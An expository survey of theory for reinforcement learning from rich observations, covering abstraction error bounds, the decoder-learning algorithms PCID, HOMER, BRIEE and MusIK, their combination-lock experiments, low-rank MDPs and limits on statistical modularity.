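States rarely behave exactly alike outside constructed examples, and an agent that estimates probabilities from data could not verify that they do. A learned representation usually merges states that behave only nearly alike. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) bounds the resulting loss of reward.

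Their setting has no fixed last step, and a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this sum is also the highest possible value.

The agent builds a small model over the codes by averaging the rewards and transitions of the merged states, and then follows the policy that is optimal in this model. Let ρ be the largest difference between a state's expected reward and the model's reward for its code. Let τ be the largest transition error, which is the sum over all groups of the difference between the state's true probability of moving there and the model's probability. With enough data to estimate the averages exactly, the policy's value in every state is within

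2/(1 − γ)² · (ρ + γτ / (2(1 − γ)))

of the best possible. If ρ and τ are both zero, the grouping is a bisimulation and the agent loses nothing.

The expression in brackets is the error from one step. The reward may be wrong by up to ρ. A transition error of τ means that the model assigns up to τ/2 of the probability to the wrong groups, and landing in a wrong group changes the future value by at most 1/(1 − γ). These one-step errors accumulate over the effective horizon, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ) outside the brackets. Because the agent compares actions using these wrong values, it may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one by the same amount, hence the factor of 2. It can repeat this mistake at every step, which gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

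The reward error is thus multiplied by the square of the effective horizon and the transition error by its cube. For ρ = τ = 0.001, the bound gives:

| Effective horizon | Loss from reward error | Loss from transition error | Total | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 990 | 1,010 | 100 |

With a horizon of 10, a code that is wrong by one part in a thousand loses at most 11% of the achievable value. With a horizon of 100, the bound for the same code guarantees nothing, because it doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss, which is 100. Both errors would have to fall to 0.00001 to bring the bound back to about 10%, so a horizon ten times as long requires a code about a hundred times as accurate.

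Some of this growth comes from choosing a policy with the faulty model. For a policy fixed in advance, *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in the predicted value by a reward term that grows linearly with the effective horizon and a transition term that grows with its square. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) also finds that the transition term grows as H² in episodes of H steps. Its bound covers any Markov policy that acts on the codes, although the sequence of codes is in general no longer Markov, because when a code merges slightly different states, the next code can depend on which of them the agent was in. The cubic growth may also overstate the worst case, since Jiang and colleagues cite a bound by Paduraru and colleagues that is smaller by one factor of the effective horizon but assumes plentiful data.

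How one measures the transition error matters for images. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow merged states to differ by up to ε in reward and in the probability of reaching each individual group, so their bound contains the number of original states as a factor. For the 3.1 million strings at one level of the 20-level lock and an effective horizon of 20, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 4 × 10^-10. Jiang and colleagues add up the differences over all groups before taking the maximum, so their bound lacks this factor and can apply to any number of images.

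Abel and colleagues prove that merging states whose optimal action values are within ε of each other loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. In their experiments, they solved each problem first and then merged states greedily, with an effective horizon of 20, for which the bound is 800ε. In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact abstraction could not merge any. Larger values of ε gave steadily fewer states and a gradual loss of value. In Taxi, where the agent must pick up and deliver passengers, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states with no loss of value, although the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of 20. Beyond 0.025, performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task's single goal, since an agent that cannot make one essential distinction may never reach it. The combination lock has the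 same weakness, because merging a good state with the dead state at a single level can make the reward unreachable.

### Choosing between a coarse and a fine code

Echchahed and Castro describe a good representation as a balance between over-abstraction and under-abstraction. Over-abstraction merges states that the agent needs to distinguish, and more data cannot repair the loss. Under-abstraction splits one state into redundant copies, which slows learning.

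The full bound of Jiang and colleagues includes both. Inside the brackets it has a third term, the estimation error,

1/(1 − γ) · √(log(2NA/δ) / (2n)),

for N codes, A actions and a failure probability δ, where n is the number of samples for the code and action with the least data. With three codes, four actions, an effective horizon of 10 and 95% confidence, this term adds 1.1 to the loss when n is ten million, or 120 million samples in total. If each of the 3.1 million strings has its own code, the merging errors vanish, but the same estimation error requires about 4 × 10^14 samples. An agent with little data may therefore do better with a coarse code that is slightly wrong than with a fine one that is exactly right.

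The agent doesn't know ρ and τ, so it cannot compare the two bounds directly. Jiang and colleagues propose a statistical test for choosing between a coarse code and a refinement of it. The agent computes the optimal values under the coarse code, then applies one more step of dynamic programming using averages for the fine code's groups. If the values change by more than sampling noise could explain, the coarse code has merged states that should be kept separate, and the agent switches to the fine one. The chosen code's guarantee is worse than the better code's by at most a factor proportional to the effective horizon. However, the test assumes that the data come from a distribution that covers every state and action, so its guarantee does not extend to an agent that is still exploring.

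## Learning a decoder and exploring at the same time

An agent can avoid the circular difficulty by working through the episode one level at a time. Suppose it has a policy for reaching each of the three latent states at level 11 of the 20-level lock. It picks one of these policies at random, follows it to level 11 and then takes a random action. A third of its episodes arrive in a good state of level 12, compared with one in 2,048 under random play. This data is balanced enough for the agent to learn a decoder for level 12, use it to find a policy for each state there, and go on to level 13.

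This procedure builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every latent state about as often as any policy could. The algorithms PCID, HOMER and MusIK each build one, while BRIEE counts visits to learned codes instead. All four have to learn a decoder without state labels, and they differ mostly in the prediction task they use to learn it.

### PCID: predicting where an observation came from

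Du and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the same latent state, so their algorithm, Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding (PCID), needs no decoder at level 1. At each later level it takes five steps.

1. It collects episodes by following a random policy from the previous level's cover and then taking a random action. From each episode it records the decoded previous state, the action and the new observation.
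2. It trains a function g to predict the previous state and action from the new observation. With M states per level and K actions, there are MK possible pairs. The target is a list of MK numbers, with a 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 for the rest. Training is ordinary least-squares regression over a class of functions G.
3. It applies g to further observations and clusters the outputs. The clustering routine takes any output as a centre, assigns every output within a small distance to it, and repeats until none are left. Each cluster stands for one latent state, and the new decoder maps an observation to the nearest centre.
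4. It estimates the latent dynamics by counting how often each action leads from each decoded state to each new one.
5. For each new state, it uses dynamic programming on these estimates to find the policy most likely to reach that state.

The agent has no label for the state that produced the new observation, so the second step uses the previous state and the action taken there instead.

Predicting the past in this way recovers the state because of how squared error behaves. For a fixed observation x′, the output that minimises the expected squared distance to the targets is their average. The average of lists that each contain a single 1 is the list of probabilities P(s, a | x′), the chance that each state and action came just before x′. Let ν(s, a) be the share of episodes in which the agent took action a in state s at the previous level, and let s′ be the state that produced x′. By Bayes'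 rule,

P(s, a | x′) = q(x′ | s′) p(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) / Σ q(x′ | s′) p(s′ | s̃, ã) ν(s̃, ã),

where the sum runs over all previous pairs (s̃, ã). The emission probability q(x′ | s′) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã) ν(s̃, ã).

Du and colleagues call this list the backward probability vector of s′. It depends on the observation only through the underlying state, so with enough data all images of one state receive the same output, however different they look. The argument makes no assumptions about the images' appearance, but it requires decodability, because the factor cancels only if x′ comes from a single state. It also requires realizability, meaning that G contains a function with the right output for each block.

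### Separability

Clustering works only if different states have different backward vectors, so Du and colleagues assume γ-separability. This means that when the agent tries all previous states and actions equally often, the vectors of any two states at the same level differ by at least γ. The difference is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which is at most 2. In the terms of the previous section, γ is above zero only if no two states are backward kinematically inseparable.

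If the latent dynamics are deterministic, γ is always 2. Each state-action pair then leads to only one next state, so it has a non-zero entry in only that state's backward vector. The backward vectors of two different states therefore have no non-zero entries in common, and since each vector sums to 1, the total difference between them is 2.

In the lock, there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of previous state and action beyond level 2. In the deterministic version, one action from each good state leads to state 1, so the vector of state 1 has two entries of ½. The vector of state 2 has two entries of ½ in other places, and that of the dead state has eight entries of ⅛ in the remaining places. In the stochastic version, each good action has a 10% chance of leading to the other good state, so the vectors of states 1 and 2 have the same four non-zero positions. The entries there are 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and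 0.05 for one state and 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45 for the other. The vectors differ by 0.4 in each of the four positions, so γ falls from 2 to 1.6. If each good action led to either good state with equal probability, the two vectors would be identical and γ would be zero.

### What PCID costs

Deterministic dynamics make the algorithm simpler as well as more accurate. A fixed sequence of actions always reaches the same state, so the agent can label each episode with the sequence it followed and doesn't need its earlier decoders. It can also repeat a sequence, average the outputs of g and cluster the averages, which contain less noise. Du and colleagues prove that this version finds policies that reach every state with certainty after a number of episodes of order

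M²K²H log|G|,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For M = 3, K = 4 and H = 20, the product M²K²H is 2,880. If the learner only has to choose which three of the 23 bits mark the state, log|G| is about 7.5 and the total is about 22,000, compared with the two million that random play needs for one reward. (The true capacity of G is somewhat larger, since it must also include the possible output vectors.)

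Finding the best action sequence for a reward takes another MKH³/ε² episodes, or 9.6 million for ε = 0.1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' formula for deterministic environments gave three trillion for the same lock, although it applies to a class of value functions, not decoders.

The guarantee for stochastic dynamics is much weaker in practice. The number of episodes it requires grows with 1/γ² and with powers of 1/μ, where μ is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest state. The guarantee also applies only when the cover's error is below roughly μ³γ/(M⁴K³H). For the stochastic 20-level lock, μ is 0.9 and this limit is about 10⁻⁵. At that error, the formula for estimating the latent dynamics alone gives about 10¹⁴ episodes per level, while the best setting for this lock in the experiments used 300.

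### How a random start defeats PCID

Misra and colleagues show that PCID depends on every episode starting in the same state. Suppose instead that each episode begins in room A or room B with equal probability, and that the only way onward is left from A and right from B. No state or action precedes the first observation, so the regression has no target and PCID treats A and B as a single state. Its policies choose actions from decoded states, so they take the same action in both rooms and get through half the time. A policy that chose actions from the image itself could always get through.

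If the way onward leads at random to one of two similar rooms, those rooms have the same backward vector, so PCID merges them too and again succeeds half the time. With 20 such stages in a row, its best policy succeeds in about one in a million episodes.

Merged labels can also spoil the decoder at levels where the true states are separable. Suppose going left from A leads to room C and going left from B leads to room D. The full backward vectors of C and D do not overlap. But PCID records both as "start, left", so the regression target is the same and the code merges C with D. The error then passes into the labels for the next level.

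### HOMER: telling real transitions from imposters

HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, does not use labels from an earlier decoder. To learn a grouping for level h, it collects two independent transitions, (x₁, a₁, x₁′) and (x₂, a₂, x₂′), each by following a policy chosen at random from the previous level's cover and then taking a random action. It then flips a coin, as the blog post *HOMER* describes. On heads, it stores the first transition and labels it real. On tails, it stores (x₁, a₁, x₂′), which joins the start of the first transition to the end of the second, and labels it an imposter. Some imposters are possible transitions, since x₂′ may come from a state that could have followed x₁.

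HOMER trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier has a bottleneck, so it can use the observations only through discrete codes. One encoder φF maps x to one of N codes, another encoder φB maps x′ to one of N codes, and a table w gives the probability that the transition is real for each combination of codes and action:

f(x, a, x′) = w(φF(x), a, φB(x′)).

The best possible classifier follows from Bayes' rule. Real and imposter transitions are equally common and have the same distribution of x and a. After x and a, the observation x′ appears with probability P(x′ | x, a) in a real transition. In an imposter it appears with its overall frequency in the data, ρ(x′). The probability that the transition is real is therefore

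P(x′ | x, a) / (P(x′ | x, a) + ρ(x′)).

If φB gives x₁′ and x₂′ the same code, an optimal classifier must give the same output for both, whatever x and a came before. This requires P(x₁′ | x, a) / ρ(x₁′) = P(x₂′ | x, a) / ρ(x₂′) for every x and a, so P(x₁′ | x, a) and P(x₂′ | x, a) always have the same ratio. That is the definition of backward inseparability, so the bottleneck merges only observations that exploration can safely treat alike. If N is larger than necessary, the classifier may split a state into copies, which produces some redundant policies.

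The harder lock with ten actions illustrates what each encoder learns. Each good state has one good action, which leads to either good state of the next level with equal probability, and the other nine lead to the dead state. If half of the collected episodes are in a good state before the random action, each good state accounts for 2.5% of the arrivals and the dead state for 95%. When the agent takes the good action and arrives in a good state, the optimal classifier gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%, whichever good state it reached. A wrong action followed by a good state gets zero. φB can therefore merge the two good states, since the output is the same for both as arrivals. φF has to keep them apart if their good actions differ, because the output then depends on which one the agent left. HOMER uses φB alone to explore and combines the two codes when a model of the environment is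 needed.

### One policy for each group

Once it has a grouping for level h, HOMER trains one policy for each group, with a reward of 1 for landing in that group at level h and 0 otherwise. Misra and colleagues prove that adding one more action to each policy for level h − 1, which would take less work, can fail. Suppose that going straight leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and both rooms lead to the exit. Going left leads to room 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end, and going right does the same for room 2. The best policy for reaching room 1 is then to go left, and the best for room 2 is to go right. Extending either policy reaches the exit with probability at most 0.6, while going straight first allows the agent to reach it every time.

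HOMER therefore optimises the whole policy with policy search by dynamic programming, which works backwards from step h − 1. At each step t, the agent follows a policy chosen at random from the cover for that step, takes a random action, and then follows the policies already learned for the later steps. It learns which action to take at step t from the observation, the action and the eventual reward.

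HOMER explores without using optimism, the principle behind count-based bonuses, or the task's reward. After it has built the covers for all levels, it runs the same policy search again with the task's reward.

### The price of reachability

Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, HOMER's cover reaches every latent state at least half as often as the best policy for that state, and that its final policy is within ε of optimal. Their proof doesn't need the fixed start or separability that the proof for PCID requires. It does assume that the environment is a Block MDP, in which the noise in each observation is independent of the noise before it, and that the function classes are rich enough. With N codes and A actions, learning the groupings takes on the order of N⁸A⁴H/η³ episodes, plus a term containing log|Φ|. The final policy search takes on the order of N²H³A/ε² episodes,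 multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies.

The reachability parameter η is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach state. In the lock it is ½. If even the best policy for reaching that state gets there only once in a thousand episodes, the factor 1/η³ is a billion, and if η is zero there is no guarantee. The user must also supply a lower bound on η in advance.

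This dependence comes from building the cover level by level. The agent chooses among N policies at random, and the policy for a given state may reach it only half as often as the best policy would, so a state with η = 0.001 may appear in as few as one in 2,000N episodes. With too few examples of that state, the classifier may merge it with another, and later levels then build on an incomplete cover.

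Yet such a state hardly affects the expected reward. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, a state that no policy reaches more than once in a thousand episodes can change a policy's value by at most 0.001. An algorithm that only has to find a good policy should be able to ignore it.

### BRIEE: bonuses on learned codes

BRIEE, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, introduced, removes the reachability assumption by returning to optimism. In each round, the agent collects data with its current policy plus some random actions, and relearns the codes for all levels at once. It then adds to the reward a bonus proportional to

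1/√(λ + n(code, a)),

where n counts how often the agent has taken action a under that code and λ is a small correction. Finally, it plans a new policy for the combined reward. This is the natural fix for count-based exploration, with a proof that it works even though the early codes may be poor.

The proof uses the accuracy of each round's codes on the data collected so far. If the new policy is still far from optimal, its average bonus or prediction error must be large, so it visits codes and actions that the data cover poorly. The next round then has better data for those cases. A state that the agent can hardly ever reach contributes little to these averages, so the proof needs no lower bound on η.

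BRIEE learns its codes by training two networks against each other. In a Block MDP, the expected value of any function of the next observation depends only on the current latent state and the action, so a code that preserves the state is enough, together with the action, to predict it. If a code merges two states with different transitions, some of these predictions will be wrong. BRIEE trains one network, the discriminator, to find a function that the current codes predict badly. It then trains the other to produce codes that can predict every function found so far. These two steps repeat until the discriminator finds no such function.

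Training against an adversary in this way increases the number of episodes the guarantee requires. The bound is of order S⁸A¹⁴H⁹ log|Φ|/ε⁴ for S latent states, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes instead of the usual four. Going from four actions to ten multiplies the bound by about 370,000.

### MusIK: inferring the action from a later observation

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, returned to building covers level by level, but without assuming reachability. Their algorithm, MusIK, trains a network to infer which action the agent took at step t from the observation at step t and another at a later step h. Suppose that the agent acts at random at step t and then follows a fixed policy. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the action in hindsight:

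P(a | sₜ, sₕ) = P(sₕ | sₜ, a) / Σ P(sₕ | sₜ, ã),

where the sum runs over all actions ã. The denominator doesn't depend on a. The action that is most likely in hindsight is therefore also the one most likely to bring the agent from sₜ to sₕ. The network that learns the code also tells the agent how to act, with no separate reward for reaching each group.

MusIK uses this for each target level h, working backwards from step h − 1 to step 1. The codes are arbitrary labels, so they don't identify which of the agent's policies for the later steps leads to which state. MusIK therefore chooses among those policies at random during data collection and trains the network to infer the choice along with the action. The resulting policy uses the current observation to pick both an action and the policy to follow afterwards.

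The cover that MusIK builds may omit any state that no policy reaches with probability at least ε. It must reach every other state at least a quarter as often as the policy most likely to reach that state. Mhammedi and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to build the cover grows as 1/ε², the best possible rate in ε. To optimise a reward to within ε, however, the agent has to set the threshold for omitted states at ε/(2SH²), because losses from many rare states can add up over an episode. The smaller threshold multiplies the number of episodes needed to build the cover by 4S²H⁴, although the rate is still 1/ε².

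The table compares the four algorithms. L is log|Φ|, or log|G| for PCID. The last column omits constants and other logarithms, and its entry for HOMER is the simplified form from Mhammedi and colleagues' comparison.

| Algorithm | Prediction task | Exploration | Assumptions beyond a Block MDP and rich enough function classes | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCID (2019) | Previous state and action | Policy cover | Fixed start, separability, reachability | S²A²HL if deterministic |
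| HOMER (2019) | Real or imposter transition | Policy cover | Reachability | S⁶AH(S²A³ + L) / min(ε², η³) |
| BRIEE (2022) | Functions of the next observation | Optimistic bonuses | None | S⁸A¹⁴H⁹L / ε⁴ |
| MusIK (2023) | Earlier action from a later observation | Policy cover without rare states | None | S¹⁰A²H⁴(AS³ + L) / ε² |

The exponents of S are not directly comparable, because Du and colleagues count the states at one level and Mhammedi and colleagues count those at all levels. None of the bounds is a realistic estimate for a particular problem, and Mhammedi and colleagues describe the dependence on S, A and H as loose for all the efficient algorithms. MusIK is simpler to train than BRIEE or HOMER. It needs only a standard classification loss, whereas BRIEE needs adversarial training and HOMER needs a separate policy search for each group.

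### The lock experiments

Du and colleagues compared PCID, which received only the bits, with two algorithms that received the latent state. They counted a lock as solved when the average reward reached half the best possible, and reported the median of 25 runs. Ordinary Q-learning failed to solve the 15-level lock within 100,000 episodes, but solved it after 170,000 in a longer run. A near-optimal form of Q-learning with exploration bonuses solved every lock, and PCID needed about five times as many episodes at every length. The number of episodes PCID needed grew almost linearly with the number of levels, even though longer locks also have more noise bits.

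In a second version of the test, the observations were lists of real numbers with Gaussian noise, so observations from different states could overlap. PCID worked well when the noise was low. At a standard deviation of 0.3, it failed on the stochastic 40-level lock with linear functions and on the 30-level locks with neural networks. Even the best decoder would misclassify about 2% of observations at this noise level, so about half of all 40-level episodes would contain at least one error. PCID also failed if the user set the number of clusters too low, but it still worked if the number was too high.

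In the harder lock of Misra and colleagues, each episode starts in a random good state. Each observation is a fixed rotation of a vector that combines the state and the level with Gaussian noise, so no single coordinate identifies the state. They gave each algorithm up to ten million episodes. Zhang and colleagues and Mhammedi and colleagues later tested their own algorithms on nearly the same environment.

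| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PPO and A2C, two standard deep learning methods | 3 levels |
| Optimistic planning on generic random features | 12 levels |
| PPO and A2C with a novelty bonus | 25 levels |
| PCID | None at any length |
| HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK | 100 levels |

PPO and A2C learned to collect only the small reward for entering the dead state. The novelty bonus is the error of a network trained to copy the outputs of another, fixed network. This error is larger on unfamiliar observations, so the bonus rewards the agent for reaching them. With this bonus, the agent solved the task with 25 levels but not with 50.

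PCID's failure is the most informative result for the theory because it shows that the algorithm itself needs separability, not only its proof. The two good states of this lock have identical backward vectors, so γ is zero, and PCID could not separate them at any level. HOMER's only mistake in 100 levels was to merge two states that it should have kept apart. This did no harm because HOMER's policies don't act on the codes.

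BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER. Zhang and colleagues also tested BRIEE on two variants with 30 levels. In one, the observation determined only a probability distribution over latent states, so the environment was no longer a Block MDP. BRIEE still matched an algorithm that was given the correct features, while PPO with the novelty bonus failed completely. In the other, each step into a good state earned a reward, and BRIEE learned about twice as fast as with the misleading rewards. HOMER cannot gain this speedup because it ignores rewards while exploring. At 100 levels, HOMER and BRIEE each needed almost three times as many episodes as MusIK.

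The differences among these three algorithms are less reliable than the gap between them and PPO. Zhang and colleagues reused HOMER's published results, and Mhammedi and colleagues reused the published results for the other two algorithms. Misra and colleagues measured the time to reach half of the optimal value, whereas the later papers measured the time to find an optimal policy. HOMER and MusIK also extended the previous level's policies by one action, a shortcut that works in this lock but not in general.

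### What the locks leave untested

Misra and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. The locks are very hard to explore, but their states are easy to decode, because a linear function of the observation recovers the state, apart from the effect of noise. A linear decoder for the 100-level lock has only a few hundred weights per level. Success therefore shows that an algorithm can coordinate exploration with learning a simple decoder over 100 steps. It is little evidence that the same would work with camera images, where the right decoder may be a deep network that needs a lot of data to train even with state labels.

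The locks also fit the theory's assumptions in ways that a robot's surroundings would not. Each level has three discrete states, and the agent always knows which level it is on. The noise is independent from step to step, whereas a moving background stays correlated from one image to the next.

The locks also don't test the main theoretical advance of BRIEE and MusIK, that they need no lower bound on reachability. For each state of the harder lock, some policy reaches it at least half the time, so HOMER's assumption of such a bound easily holds. An environment with many rarely reached states would be a more direct test, but neither paper reports an experiment on one.

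## Which latent dynamics remain learnable from rich observations

PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK all need more episodes as the number of latent states grows. A control panel with 20 switches has about a million states, and the joint angles of a robot arm can take infinitely many values. An agent that observes the state directly does not have to visit every state, because many methods generalise across states when the environment has some regular structure. An agent that receives images can use these methods only if it can also learn a decoder.

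### Low-rank transitions

The best-studied extension of the Block MDP is the low-rank MDP. Its transition probabilities have the form

P(x′ | x, a) = φ(x, a) · μ(x′),

where φ and μ each return a list of d numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The agent knows neither function. (If it knows φ, the model is a linear MDP, for which efficient algorithms already existed.)

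Every Block MDP has this form. Let φ(x, a) list the probabilities of moving to each latent state. Let μ(x′) have the emission probability q(x′ | s′) in the entry for the state s′ that emits x′, and zeros elsewhere. Their inner product is p(s′ | s, a) · q(x′ | s′), the Block MDP's transition probability, so d is at most the number of latent states. At one level of the 20-level lock, three features are enough to reproduce all 4 × 10^13 transition probabilities between strings.

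Low-rank MDPs also include environments that no small Block MDP can describe. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove in *FLAMBE* that for any number M there is an environment with M observations and d = 2 that needs M latent states as a Block MDP. Suppose each image shows one of M shades of grey. The environment tosses a coin with a different bias for each shade, then draws the next shade from one of two distributions according to the result. The probabilities of heads and tails determine the distribution of the next shade, so d is 2. No two shades have the same transition probabilities, so no two can share a block. The coin's result affects the future only through the next image, so the agent still needs no memory.

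The features are useful because the action values of every policy are linear in them. If V is the expected value of what follows, then

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′) = r(x, a) + φ(x, a) · w, where w = Σ μ(x′) V(x′).

An agent that knows φ and the reward therefore has only d weights to learn for each step, however many images there are.

A small d does not make φ easy to find. Agarwal and colleagues consider M images, each with its own correct choice between two actions. The correct action leads to a win and the other to a loss, so d is 2. But learning the right choice for one image doesn't help with the others. For any algorithm that plays at most M/2 episodes, in some environment of this kind its policy falls at least 1/8 short of the best possible with probability at least 1/8. The learner still needs a class Φ of candidate features that contains the right ones.

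### Learning features while exploring

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm FLAMBE alternates between fitting a model and planning where to collect more data. It follows its current exploration policies, takes a random action, and records x, a and x′. It then uses maximum likelihood estimation to choose the candidates φ and μ that make the recorded transitions most probable, maximising the sum of log(φ(x, a) · μ(x′)) over the data.

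FLAMBE explores by looking for directions in feature space that it has rarely visited. It keeps a matrix C, which starts as the identity matrix and accumulates the average of φφᵀ under each policy chosen so far. The quantity φᵀC⁻¹φ is large when φ points in a direction that those policies seldom produce. If φ contains a single 1 that marks the current state and action, this quantity is 1/(1 + n), where n is the expected number of visits, so it extends visit counts to features that overlap. FLAMBE uses its learned model to find the policy that makes the quantity largest, adds that policy to the set, and repeats until no policy can make it large.

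The final model is accurate under every policy, so the agent can later plan for any reward. The guarantee holds without a lower bound on reachability. However, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε^10, so halving the error ε requires 1,024 times as many episodes.

*Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) reduced this growth to 1/ε² with the Rep-UCB algorithm, which uses the task's reward from the start. After each episode, it refits φ and μ to all the data so far, adds a bonus proportional to √(φᵀC⁻¹φ) to the reward, and plans a new policy in the learned model. In a Block MDP, where φ can mark a single code and action, this is the bonus BRIEE uses.

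The proof is difficult because the features change after every episode. An agent with fixed features can choose a bonus that exceeds the model's error at every observation, but this is not possible with learned features because the learned model and the true one do not share a representation. Uehara and colleagues instead prove that the bonus is large enough on average over an episode. They then measure the agent's progress in terms of the true features, which appear only in the proof.

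Later work has reduced the bound further. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Opt-AC, which improves its policy step by step inside the learned model and needs only ordinary regression as a subroutine. The paper compares Opt-AC with earlier methods, including RAFFLE, a reward-free algorithm by Cheng and colleagues. The table gives the number of episodes, omitting constants and logarithms, and its value for the 20-level lock with d = 3, A = 4 and ε = 0.1.

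| Algorithm | Episodes | 20-level lock |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE (2020) | H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Rep-UCB (2021) | H⁷d⁴A²/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| RAFFLE (2023) | H⁵d⁴A²/ε² | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Opt-AC (2026) | H⁵d³A²/ε² | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | HdA/ε² | 2 × 10⁴ |

Only the bounds for RAFFLE and Opt-AC are below the lock's 1.1 trillion possible action sequences, and the omitted constants could push them above that number. The gap to the lower bound is still a factor of several million.

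All four algorithms also need a class of candidates for μ, so they have to model how probable every possible next image is. The Block MDP methods HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK do not need such a model. Some algorithms for low-rank MDPs need only Φ, but the best bound for them in Huang and colleagues' comparison grows as d⁹.

### Spectral representations

The features of a low-rank MDP are closely related to the singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table of numbers into simple components. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the transition probabilities:

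P(x′ | x, a) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ(x, a) vᵢ(x′).

Any well-behaved environment has such a decomposition if the sum may have infinitely many terms, so the substantive assumption is that a manageable number is enough. The functions uᵢ then serve as features, and action values are linear in them for the reason given above. These features depend only on the environment, whereas successor features, an older representation that summarises which states an agent will visit in future, change with the agent's policy.

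Maximum likelihood is hard to use with images because the predicted probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible next images. The paper organises several methods that avoid this problem into one framework. One of them, noise-contrastive estimation, learns features by training a classifier to distinguish real next observations from random ones, much as HOMER does.

The researchers tested these methods on more than 20 simulated control tasks, some with the state given as numbers and some with camera images. The spectral methods generally outperformed comparable algorithms that learn no model of the dynamics, especially on tasks with more complex dynamics. With images, they matched or beat leading model-based algorithms without generating imagined trajectories. These results are good evidence that transition features help a neural network learn action values, but weaker evidence for the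 theory, since a network can benefit from such features even if no small set of them describes the transitions exactly.

### Continuous latent states

For a robot arm, another natural assumption is that nearby states behave similarly. *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* studies this case under the name RichCLD. The latent state is a short list of real numbers, and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the state changes the distribution of the next state at most proportionally.

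If the agent could see the state, it could divide the continuous state space into small cells and treat each cell as one state. To do this from observations, it first needs a decoder, and the usual methods for learning one do not extend to continuous spaces. HOMER, for instance, groups observations with matching dynamics, but in a continuous space two images almost never come from exactly the same state. The paper therefore introduces a new training objective and proves that an algorithm based on it is efficient in samples and computation.

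It also proves that some versions of the Lipschitz condition are enough for efficient learning when the agent sees the state, but not when the agent has to decode the state from rich observations.

### A known environment that is hard to decode

In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) turned this finding into a general question. If an agent can learn a class of environments efficiently when it sees the state, can it still do so when it sees only observations from which the state can be decoded? The agent is given a class Φ of candidate decoders that contains the correct one. The original class of environments is statistically modular if the number of episodes needed to learn from observations is polynomial in the number needed with visible states and in log|Φ|.

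Their main result is that many standard classes are not statistically modular. The proof uses N binary trees, numbered 1 to N, each with N leaves numbered the same way. An episode starts at the root of a random tree. The agent goes left or right at each step until it reaches a leaf, and receives a reward of 1 if the leaf's number equals the tree's number. An agent that sees the state and knows these rules has nothing to learn, because it can walk straight to the matching leaf, such as leaf 5 in tree 5.

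Now suppose the observations show the tree's number shifted by an unknown amount k, wrapping around after N. With a shift of 3, tree 5 looks like tree 8. Everything else is visible, and the agent still knows all the rules. The class Φ contains one decoder for each of the N possible shifts, so log|Φ| is only log N.

The agent cannot learn the shift k from the transitions, because all the trees have the same shape and every tree is equally likely at the start. Only the reward depends on k. If the agent walks to leaf 2 in a tree labelled 8, it learns only whether k is 6. Each episode therefore tests one value of k. Amortila and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of N/log N episodes to find a near-optimal policy.

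For trees with 20 decisions, N is about a million and log|Φ| is about 14. An agent that tries the shifts one by one needs about 524,000 episodes on average. This is consistent with the guarantees for Block MDPs, which allow the number of episodes to grow with the number of latent states, because these trees have about two trillion latent states. But it rules out a general guarantee in which the number of episodes needed for decoding depends only on log|Φ|.

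### Which kinds of structure survive

Amortila and colleagues used the trees and a one-step variant to classify many of the structures that reinforcement learning theory relies on. These are the main entries.

| Structure of the latent environment | Statistically modular? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few latent states | Yes | Block MDP algorithms apply |
| Low rank | Yes | The observed transitions have the same dimension d |
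| Known, with no randomness | Yes | The agent can play the best action sequence without looking |
| Linear MDP with known features | Only if the cost may grow with the number of actions | The one-step variant has N actions |
| Known, with randomness | No | The N trees |
| Optimal values linear in known features | No | The N trees |
| A small grouping that preserves optimal action values | No | The N trees |
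| A small bisimulation | Open | |
| Every policy's visits to states and actions linear in a few features | Open, but yes if the cost may grow with the number of actions | |

The only randomness in the trees is the choice of the starting tree. If the starting tree were fixed, the agent could work out the winning sequence in advance and ignore its observations.

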